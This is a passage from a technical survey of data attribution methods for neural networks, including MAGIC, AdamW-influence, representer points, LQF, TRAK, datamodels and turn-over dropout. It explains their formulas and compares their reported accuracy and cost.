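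Computing the double sum doesn't require comparing every example with all the later ones. Working backwards from the last step, the method collects the later examples in a single matrix $M=\sum e_zg_z^\top$, and the formula reduces to $e_i=\eta_s(g_i-Mg_i)$. For a whole network $M$ would be as large as the Hessian, so the method first compresses the gradients, much as LoGRA does. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, $M$ takes up only 67 megabytes. The method has to record a compressed gradient for every example during training and then store an embedding of the same size. After that, a new query takes one gradient, plus one dot product per training example.

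The weak point is the replacement for the Hessian, which works better for the classification losses of language models than for squared error. In the two-step run, it would estimate the second step's curvature as 96 instead of 1, because the target of 10 is far away.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a small open language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Average influence was high very briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long time, and rose again towards the end. We would expect the late rise from the formula, since few updates remain to overwrite what the model learns from those examples.

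They then used gradient similarity to choose better training batches. Choosing them only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half the run, worked about as well as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the first 4% gave about half the benefit. These results support the pattern, though they don't test the influence of any individual example.

### MAGIC: differentiating through training

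Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative without approximating the curvature at all. Suppose each training example has a weight $w_i$, normally 1, that multiplies its loss throughout training. The query's final loss is then a function $f(w)$ of the weights, and removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so

$$I(i,q)\approx-\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

For plain gradient descent, this derivative is the same as SGD-influence with exact Hessians. MAGIC also handles optimisers such as Adam. It uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which works backwards through training and recomputes parts of the run, so it needs only a few saved states. The derivative is exact, but the estimated effect of removing an example is still a linear extrapolation.

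MAGIC places three requirements on training:

1. It must be deterministic, with fixed initial parameters, batch order and other random choices, so that repeating the run gives the same model.
2. It must consist of a sequence of differentiable updates.
3. It must be smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect.

Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that one can often build a smooth version, but only before training the model, so the method is hard to apply to an existing model. It also requires the data and the full training recipe.

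When these conditions hold, MAGIC is very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples and retrained with the same random choices. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual losses had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, which most estimators get wrong.

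These figures aren't comparable with SOURCE's 0.46. SOURCE predicted the average result of removing half of the data and training with new random seeds. MAGIC predicted how one particular run would have changed if much less of the data had been removed. The earlier methods estimate averages, so they were also at a disadvantage in MAGIC's test. Predicting an average with MAGIC would require repeating it for several seeds.

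The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that each query needs its own pass back through training, which takes about as much compute as training the model. One pass gives the influence of every training example on that query, so MAGIC is practical for a few important queries about a model, but not for thousands.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining queries. The derivative of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their derivatives, so one backward pass can compute the scores for any weighted mixture of queries. A forward pass through the run then measures how closely each query's scores align with the mixture's. After several such pairs, the method estimates each query's scores as a combination of the mixtures' scores. This works best when many queries depend on similar training data.

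Chen and colleagues choose the mixtures with two methods, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to minimise the total error in the scores, which favours queries with large influences. SPELL gives all queries equal importance and is designed to produce a high LDS. On ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each method beat the existing alternatives on the measure it was designed for.

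### When the run is long

Exact differentiation can still fail. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to all 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over the whole run, but the usual 32-bit number format can only represent values up to about $10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

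Limiting the size of the derivative at each step removed the overflow but didn't make the scores useful. The LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, and with only 12 retrained subsets per run, neither was distinguishable from zero. MAGIC's earlier successes were in training an image classifier and fine-tuning a language model, both of which probably took far fewer steps.

The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, continued training for 100 steps from each, and estimated the influence of the text used in those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and at least 0.86 for the fourth. On the same retrained models, a gradient dot product from a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero. With the smaller model, MAGIC's LDS fell to −0.08 when the stretch was 400 steps long,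 though that test also used smaller batches.

Even the accurate scores described only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same pieces of text correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. Broader patterns did carry over. For example, worked arithmetic problems were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces, so their average score was close to zero. Yet when they removed all the worked problems from a longer continuation of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. The scores from a short stretch of training could predict the effects of small removals in that stretch, but their average did not show how much the model depended on this kind of data.

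### Three sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the causes of such errors. They compared estimates with actual retraining that kept the same seed and batches, and divided the errors into three kinds:

1. Configuration errors arise when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one.
2. Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly the assumption that a change stays small enough to follow a straight line.
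3. System errors come from rounding and from small random differences between computations on a GPU. They were minor.

The largest configuration error was the choice of optimiser. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Removing an example alters both averages, which then affect many later updates. AdamW-influence, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, therefore tracks changes in the parameters and both averages through the run. This takes about three times the memory and computation of the baseline, the embedding method of Wang and colleagues.

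It also rules out random projection, which mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately. Instead, Deng and colleagues keep a random subset of the parameters, and for language models they average the results from ten subsets. The table shows the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured influence at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

| Network | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
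|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

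When they trained the fully connected network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the order reversed, and SGD-influence scored 0.71 against 0.05 for AdamW-influence. The improvement therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimiser.

Even when the formula matches the optimiser, the straight-line error remains, and its size depends on the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. At each step, the formula ignores part of the gradient's change that grows with the square of the gap $d_t$, and the update multiplies that part by the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, the gap is itself roughly proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly halves the gap and cuts the new error at each step to about an eighth. Every later step carries the error forward and adds to it. Little error accumulates for examples from the last few steps, and Deng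 and colleagues found that AdamW-influence ranked those examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tested.

The GPT-2 experiments show both effects. With longer blocks of text than in the table, increasing the number of training blocks from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001.

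The high correlations for the digit classifiers are less impressive than they look, because those networks had barely trained. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so over 78 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, no parameter moves by much more than 0.0008. At 0.001, a common learning rate for Adam, the correlation was only 0.21 after a single pass through 4,992 images.

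Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples' scores have the largest errors. Its predictions correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89 on the digit classifiers. A user could therefore identify the least reliable scores, although the formula doesn't correct them.

### How far ahead to look when choosing data

When selecting training data, one can estimate each example's effect over a short or long stretch of training. Deng and colleagues describe the length of that stretch with a single number, $K$. At each step, the method draws a batch of candidates, estimates how each would affect the loss on a validation set $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. With $K=0$, it estimates only the immediate effect, as TracIn does. The other extreme is to estimate influence over a complete run and then retrain from scratch on the selected examples.

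A larger $K$ accounts for more of an example's later effects but accumulates more error. On the fully connected digit classifier, the best of the four values tested was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25 (the largest tested) at 0.0001. $K$ and the learning rate therefore need tuning together.

In all four settings that Deng and colleagues tested, choosing data during training with a small or moderate $K$ matched or beat selection based on a complete run. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on half of the candidates from Tulu 3, a set of instructions and answers, looking two steps ahead with AdamW-influence gave a test perplexity of 1.89, compared with 1.96 for using a complete run, 2.03 for looking ahead with SGD-influence, and 2.15 for TracIn, which was also applied to a complete run. These comparisons didn't include random selection, so they don't show how much any of the methods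 improved on it.

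## Replacing the network with a linear model: representer points, LQF and TRAK

Influence estimates go wrong largely because they use a linear approximation, while a network's outputs are nonlinear in its parameters. If the outputs were linear in the parameters and the loss were squared error, we could compute the effect of removing an example exactly. Several methods therefore replace all or part of the network with a linear model and compute influence in that model.

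### Removal in a linear model

Suppose the output for an input $x$ is $f(x)=g(x)^\top w$. The features $g(x)$ can be complicated functions of the input, but the parameters $w$ only multiply them. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(y_j-f(x_j)\big)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The Hessian is $M=\sum_j g_jg_j^\top+\lambda I$. It contains neither the parameters nor the labels, so the curvature is the same everywhere and we know it before training starts. With any positive λ there is exactly one minimum, whatever the random seed or the order of the batches. Removing example $i$ takes one product out of $M$, and a single Newton step lands on the new minimum. The prediction for a query changes by

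$$f_{-i}(q)-f(q)=-\frac{g_q^\top M^{-1}g_i\,r_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=g_i^\top M^{-1}g_i$$

where $r_i$ is the residual and $h_i$ the leverage. This is Cook's identity with a penalty added. To get the influence, we compute the query's loss at the new prediction, so the tangent error disappears too. The hard part is finding features for which such a model behaves like the network.

### Representer points

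A network's last layer is already linear in its own parameters. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use this to split a prediction into one contribution per training example. Let $a_i$ be the inputs to the last layer for example $i$, Θ the layer's weights, and $f=\Theta a$ the output before the network converts it into probabilities. If training includes a penalty $\lambda\|\Theta\|^2$ and the gradient with respect to Θ is zero, then

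$$f(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\big(a_i^\top a_q\big),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i)}$$

Each term is a representer value. It is large if the training example's last-layer features resemble the query's and the loss still has a large gradient with respect to the example's output. The decomposition is exact and doesn't require the network to be at a global minimum.

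Few networks meet the condition exactly, so Yeh and colleagues keep an existing network's features and refit its last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's own outputs. On CIFAR-10, refitting took about 7 seconds, and the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. Each query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for an influence function.

In one case, an animal classifier mistook 12 photographs of antelopes for deer. The same four training images were among the most negative contributors to the antelope score for all 12. Each of the four showed an antelope alongside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and carried the other animal's label.

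However, a representer value is a share of the current prediction and doesn't measure how the prediction would change without the example. Suppose a model has a single feature that always equals 1, a loss of half the squared error, a penalty of λ = 0.05, and two identical examples with a target of 1. The model predicts 0.91, and each example has a representer value of 0.45, but removing either one leaves the prediction at 0.91. The values also depend heavily on the penalty. If the targets are 0 and 2 instead, the values are −4.5 and +5.5. Making λ 100 times smaller changes them to −499.5 and +500.5, although the prediction only moves from 0.91 to 1.00.

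The main test was to find wrong labels in a set of car and horse images, 40% of which had flipped labels. Ranking images by representer value uncovered about as many errors as influence functions, and correcting the top-ranked images gave better test accuracy. But the classifier was a logistic regression, and when Garima and colleagues later compared methods on a deep network, representer points did much worse than TracIn.

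### LQF: linearising every layer

Restricting the analysis to the last layer ignores how training examples shape the features. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, linearise the whole network instead. LQF stands for linear quadratic fine-tuning. It starts from a network with pretrained weights $w_0$ and replaces it with its first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f^{\mathrm{lin}}_w(x)=f_{w_0}(x)+\nabla_wf_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

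The features are the gradients of the outputs at $w_0$, and they stay fixed while $w$ changes. Suppose a tiny network with weights $a$ and $b$ computes $abx$, and pretraining left $a=b=1$. For $x=1$, the linear version computes $1+(a-1)+(b-1)$. At $a=b=1.05$ it gives 1.10 while the network gives 1.1025, but at $a=b=2$ it gives 3 while the network gives 4. The approximation is good only if fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far.

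Computing the expansion with a modified forward pass takes a similar amount of computation to running the original network. Earlier researchers had trained such models, but they performed hardly better than retraining the last layer alone. LQF makes three changes.

The first is to use squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The linear model's output is a sum of tens of millions of products, which can become very large because the model lacks the layers that keep an ordinary network's outputs within bounds. Cross-entropy then saturates, and in practice only the last layer's features train effectively. Squared error keeps the outputs close to their targets and makes the loss quadratic, which the exact removal formula requires.

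The second is to rescale each training step with K-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of curvature. In one ordinary network, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest fell from 1,482 to 180 during training, which made the later steps easier. Because a linear model's curvature never changes, its later steps don't get easier in this way, but K-FAC has to be computed only once.

The third change in LQF is to replace ReLU units with Leaky-ReLU. A standard ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so its gradient there is also zero. An ordinary network may reactivate the unit later in training, but a linear model uses only the gradients at $w_0$, so any that are zero stay zero. Leaky-ReLU passes on a small fraction of a negative input, so its gradient there is not zero.

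When Achille and colleagues removed their changes one at a time, going back to cross-entropy raised the error most, followed by dropping K-FAC. K-FAC rescales the training steps without moving the minimum, so dropping it shouldn't matter if training reaches that minimum. The higher error therefore shows that training without K-FAC stopped short of the minimum, so the removal formula would not have been exact for that model. Adam reached similar accuracy without K-FAC, but K-FAC also supplies the inverse curvature needed to estimate influence.

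### Which parts of the estimate are exact

For a model with one output, Achille and colleagues give the change in a prediction as

$$f_{w^*}(q)-f_{w^*_{-i}}(q)\approx\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}\Big)\,e_i\,g_q^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $F$ is the average of the products $g_jg_j^\top$, $e_i$ is the residual divided by $N$, and $\alpha$ is $g_i^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$, which is about $N$ times the leverage.

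The bracket contains a sign error. It is roughly $1/(1+h_i)$, while the exact formula has $1/(1-h_i)$. The derivation subtracts an example's product from the curvature but uses the inverse for adding one. The two factors differ by 2% at a leverage of 0.01, but at 0.5 the printed formula gives only a third of the true change. Leverage can be high in LQF because it has far more parameters than examples, and such a model can fit almost every example individually if the penalty is weak.

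With the sign corrected, the formula is exact for the linear model at its minimum. In practice, the result is still approximate because K-FAC replaces the true inverse curvature and training stops after a finite number of steps. Each approximation is less serious than the difference between the linear model and the network an engineer would otherwise have used.

### How much accuracy linearisation costs

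Achille and colleagues measured this gap on ten image data sets, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The median increase in test error over ordinary fine-tuning was 12% for LQF, 47% for the earlier linearisation and 71% for training only the last layer. The table shows the test error (%) on six of the sets.

| Data set | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Earlier linearisation | Last layer only |
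|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Chest X-Ray | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Aircraft models | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |

The results depend on how much the task resembles ImageNet. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so the pretrained features already suit Stanford Dogs, and the methods that changed the pretrained network least did best. Telling car models apart requires new features, which a linear model can't learn. Feeding the last layer the covariance of the image features instead of their average reduced LQF's error on cars to 16.3%. LQF was usually more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning when there were only a few examples per class.

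*Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) extends linearisation to transformers and reports accuracy comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on various image tasks.

### Dropping the most and least informative images

Achille and colleagues score an image's general importance by averaging the squared change in the model's outputs on a validation set when the image is removed. In a set of flower photographs, images of easily confused species, such as English marigold and Barbeton daisy, scored highest, while distinctive flowers and near-duplicate photographs scored low. When they dropped increasing numbers of images and retrained, accuracy fell faster if they dropped the highest-scoring images first than if they dropped the lowest-scoring ones first.

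This supports the ranking as a way to shrink a data set, but it is a weak test of influence. It doesn't check the size of any predicted change or the effect on any particular query, and the paper has no comparison with leave-one-out retraining, even in the appendix. Duplicates get low scores, so a person who discards every low-scoring image may throw out all the copies.

The score comes from a companion paper, *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021), which reports that estimates from the linear model correlated well with the actual values. It also reports that linearisation was accurate for pretrained networks but not for realistic networks without pretraining, although a theory predicts that it is accurate for infinitely wide networks.

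LQF gives a nearly exact account of how the training data affected the LQF model itself. If the deployed model is an ordinary network, that account describes a different model, which makes nearly three times as many errors on Stanford Cars as the network does.

### TRAK: linearising a network after training

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, linearises the trained network around its final parameters, without changing the architecture or the training procedure.

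TRAK linearises the logit of the correct label's probability $p$, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It doesn't linearise the usual classification loss, $-\log p$, because the loss flattens out as the network becomes confident. When $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.009, while the logit rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The loss equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. Once $f$ is linear in the parameters, the network therefore becomes a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs, however many classes there are.

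Park and colleagues compute the scores in five steps:

1. Train $M$ networks, each on a random subset of the training set, usually half.
2. For each network $m$, compute the gradient of $f$ for every training example and query, and shorten it by random projection to a vector $\phi_m$ with $k$ entries.
3. Combine the vectors using the removal formula for logistic regression, without its leverage correction.
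4. Average over the networks.
5. For tasks with many classes, shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on few examples.

Before the last step, the score is

$$\tau_i(q)=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m}\phi_m(q)^\top\big(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m\big)^{-1}\phi_m(z_i)\Big)\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m}(1-p_{m,i})\Big)$$

The rows of $\Phi_m$ are the training examples' vectors, and $p_{m,i}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to the correct label of example $i$. A positive score means the example helped, but scores are in units of the logit rather than the loss.

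*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) points out that TRAK is the influence function of the linearised model, with random projection. TRAK is also close to an influence function that uses the Gauss–Newton matrix. The main difference is that TRAK leaves out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, which would give confidently classified examples less weight in the curvature.

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on photographs of cats and dogs, where the standard version had an LDS of 0.50. Restoring the leverage correction made no difference, and restoring the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ as well lowered the LDS to 0.43. Without the term $1-p_{m,i}$ the LDS was 0.39, and without the inverse matrix it was only 0.06.

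### What TRAK's accuracy costs

The next table gives the LDS and the total computing time on one GPU, including training. Datamodels are scores fitted directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks. QNLI is a test of whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 20 min, 0.27 | 60 min, 0.06 | 20,000 min, 0.04 | 2,500 min, 0.20 |
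| QNLI, BERT | 640 min, 0.42 | 284 min, 0.08 | 18,000 min, 0.11 | 176,000 min, 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2,920 min, 0.19 | 76 min, 0.01 | Over 100,000 min, 0.04 | 525,000 min, 0.14 |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK, but only with even more training runs. The comparison with influence functions is less fair, because Park and colleagues had to restrict those to the last layer. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer too and used 100 networks, its LDS on QNLI fell from 0.59 to 0.20, close to the 0.19 they report for an influence function. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore comes from using gradients from the whole network.

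Averaging over networks matters just as much. With a single network, the LDS on cats and dogs was 0.10. Using several checkpoints from each training run takes less compute than training many networks, and on CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.33, compared with 0.36 from 100 separate runs. Still, TRAK at its most accurate describes the average result of a training procedure, and someone who has only one finished model and can't train others gets a much less accurate estimate.

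TRAK also did well in tests that removed examples and retrained the model. One test used CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. For a given image and caption, removing the 400 training pairs TRAK ranked highest (less than 0.5% of the data) lowered their similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 most similar pairs lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

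The other was the fact-tracing experiment that Deng and colleagues recount. TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding the passages that stated the facts, with a retrieval score of 0.42 against 0.77. But when Park and colleagues removed TRAK's top passages, accuracy on 50 facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% when they removed BM25's and 12% when they removed the passages stating the facts. They removed about 18,000 passages each for TRAK and BM25, so those two results are comparable. They removed only about 10,800 passages stating the facts, which may explain part of the smaller effect.

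TRAK has done less well in later work. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC easily beat both baselines, one of which was TRAK, although their test favoured MAGIC.

### Strong and weak influences

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error that each approximation adds. The removal formula adds almost none, but linearisation adds an error of the same order of magnitude as the influence being estimated. The scores still separate strong influences from weak ones, because both keep roughly their original scale.

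Random projection can destroy this separation between self-influence and influence on unrelated queries. Shortening gradients from $d$ entries to $k$ multiplies an example's score on itself by about $k/d$, but its score on an unrelated query by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the unrelated score shrinks less. Tong and colleagues tested this on a classifier with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of self-influence by the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated queries. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearisation. It fell to 1.11 when gradients were projected to 100 entries and to 0.42 at 20 entries, where many unrelated examples outranked related ones.

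These results suggest using TRAK to find a few strong influences and ignoring the exact order. They are harder to apply to the choice of $k$, because the main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, and large networks usually have far more. For BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, Park and colleagues kept 4,000 numbers per gradient, far stronger compression than any in the small experiment. This still gave TRAK's highest LDS in the table. In their tests on cats and dogs, increasing $k$ beyond a certain point made the scores worse. They suspect that a small $k$ acts as regularisation, which would matter because TRAK adds no damping to the matrix it inverts.

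## Comparing different versions of the model: subsets, turn-over dropout and sampled weights

Most of the estimators so far use gradients to predict how a model would change. Another approach compares the losses of several versions of the model on the query. If the versions that learned from an example have lower losses than those that didn't, the example probably helped. This comparison needs only forward passes, in which the network computes its outputs but no gradients. The hard part is producing suitable versions with little compute.

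### Training on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of only one example per retrained model. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define influence as the change in the probability that the trained network classifies the query correctly. They calculate that estimating every influence for 50,000 images with a standard deviation below 0.1 would take millions of training runs.

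They instead train $t$ models on random subsets of the data. Every example is in some of the subsets and missing from others, so the same models can measure the influence of all the examples:

$$\hat I(i,q)=\operatorname*{mean}_{k:\,i\in S_k}c_k(q)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{k:\,i\notin S_k}c_k(q)$$

Here $c_k(q)$ is 1 if the model trained on subset $S_k$ classifies the query correctly and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the fraction of the data in each subset or the fraction left out, whichever is smaller, Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error is at most

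$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the training set. "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" used subsets containing 70% of the training data, and trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. By the formula, the typical error is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.049 with 2,000.

Most training images change the probability of a correct answer by far less than that, so the method can detect only strong influences. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images with an influence of at least 0.15. They found nearly 1,100 such pairs with each of two independent sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other.

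Retraining without any of the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs confirmed these influences. Accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and the matching images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

The estimate describes an example's average effect when 30% of the data is missing, which matters for duplicates. If a training set contains two copies of a useful image, a random 70% subset that contains one copy lacks the other about 30% of the time. Each copy therefore gets about 30% of the credit a single copy would get. If the rest of the data were always present, it would get almost none. With ten copies, the other nine are almost never all missing, so each copy gets almost no credit.

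### Datamodels

Comparing two averages treats the effects of all the other examples as noise. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, account for those effects by estimating every example's influence at once. They fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output on the query from the list of examples in its training subset:

$$f(q;S)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

The output $f$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the coefficient $\theta_i$ is the influence of example $i$. The regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Using this penalty assumes that each prediction depends on few examples.

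For CIFAR-10, every query has 50,000 coefficients, so the regression needs many trained models. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNets on random halves of the training set. Each took 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight A100 GPUs could train 40,000 a day. For subsets of 10%, they trained 1.5 million models. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 models gave less accurate predictions than one on 10,000 models with it.

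They then tested whether coefficients fitted to random subsets could predict the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 specific images from the full training set. They chose the images using the datamodel and other methods, including influence functions and TracIn. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10, with coefficients fitted to random halves of the training set, and 0.94 on a set of satellite images, with subsets containing 75% of it. Both correlations combine all the queries and group sizes, so they are high partly because removing more images usually has a larger effect.

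Datamodels were also much better than the other methods at finding small groups of training images on which a prediction depended. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for a fifth of the 300 test images they studied, removing fewer than 40 training images would cause a misclassification. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of their estimates for individual images. With the best of the other methods, they would have had to remove more than 600 training images to cause a misclassification for a fifth of the test images.

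### How turn-over dropout works

Nobody can train thousands of copies of a large model. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, avoid this by getting the different versions from a single network. Their method, turn-over dropout, adapts a common training technique. In ordinary dropout, each training step switches off a random selection of the network's units, and the selection changes every time. Turn-over dropout gives each training example a fixed selection:

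1. Assign each training example $z_i$ a random mask $m_i$, with one entry per unit. About half the entries are 0 and the rest are 2, which compensates for the missing units.
2. Whenever training uses the example, multiply the units' outputs by its mask. The units with a 0 are off, so they learn nothing directly from this example.
3. After training, flip the mask by computing $\tilde m_i=2-m_i$. This switches on exactly the units that were off for the example.
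4. Run the query through the network once with each mask and compare the losses:

$$\hat I(i,q)=L\big(q;\tilde m_i\big)-L\big(q;m_i\big)$$

The flipped mask stands in for a network trained without the example, and the original mask stands in for one trained with it. Each unit learns from a random half of the data, as each model does in subset training when the subsets are half the data.

The program doesn't have to store the masks, because it can regenerate them from a fixed random seed. Regenerating them for the whole data set at once can still take a lot of memory, so Kobayashi and colleagues suggest combining masks from a small shared collection.

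Scoring 10,000 MultiNLI examples for one query took 35 seconds with BERT. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov reported 10 minutes for influence functions with the same model, data and type of GPU, though differences between the two programs may explain part of the gap. Each training example has its own mask, so each needs its own two passes. At the same speed, scoring all of MultiNLI would take about 23 minutes per query.

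### The effect on accuracy

Turn-over dropout must be used from the start of training, and it can make the network less accurate. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it on BERT with film reviews and on VGGNet with CIFAR-10. They froze BERT's original parameters and trained only small added modules and the output layer.

| Model and data | Accuracy without turn-over dropout | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
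| BERT, 5,000 examples | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| BERT, 20,000 examples | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| VGGNet, 50,000 images | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| VGGNet, with ordinary dropout added | 92.0% | 91.3% |

With more training data, the loss of accuracy on BERT was negligible. VGGNet overfitted with turn-over dropout, but adding ordinary dropout corrected most of the overfitting. Applying the masks to every layer of either network made training unstable, so Kobayashi and colleagues masked only BERT's added modules and output layer, and VGGNet's layers after the eleventh.

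### Leakage through unmasked layers

VGGNet's early layers therefore learned from every image, and the network with the flipped mask still used those layers. This can hide part of an image's influence, but Kobayashi and colleagues expected the effect to be small because early layers mostly learn general visual features.

Feldman and Zhang showed how serious leakage can become in an extreme case. To save time, they trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but they found only 38 training images with a self-influence above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. The images had already shaped the features, so leaving them out of the last layer's training made little difference.

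Some leakage remains even if every layer has masks. Other training examples use some units that were trained on example $i$ and some that weren't. The network's errors on those examples depend on both kinds of unit, so example $i$ can indirectly affect the units that weren't trained on it.

A related method gives some evidence that masks can still confine most of an example's effect to a few units. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes example-tied dropout, in which every example trains a shared set of units plus a few units of its own. In image classifiers trained with 10% random labels, this confined the memorisation of individual images to their own units. Networks with ordinary dropout could still overfit, including to the mislabelled images.

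Kobayashi and colleagues also compared BERT's loss on training examples under the two masks. The loss kept falling with the original masks as the network fitted the examples, but with the flipped masks it stayed close to the test loss, as expected if the units had not memorised those examples.

### Chance differences between the two halves

Only one half of the network learned from example $i$, but the two halves also learned from different mixtures of the other examples, which can distort the score.

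Suppose a model has four units, A to D. Each learns the mean of the training numbers it sees, and the model predicts the average of the units that are switched on. The training numbers are 1, 2 and 6, the query is 2, and the loss is the squared error. Units A and B train on the 1, C and D on the 2, and A and C on the 6. A to D therefore learn 3.5, 1, 4 and 2.

For the 6, the prediction is 3.75 with the original mask and 1.5 with the flipped mask, so the score is −2.8, which at least has the right sign. The 1 scores +0.94 and the 2 scores −0.94, although leave-one-out retraining gives them influences of +3 and +1.25. The 1 and the 2 happen to have opposite masks, so their scores must be opposite, and the 2's score has the wrong sign.

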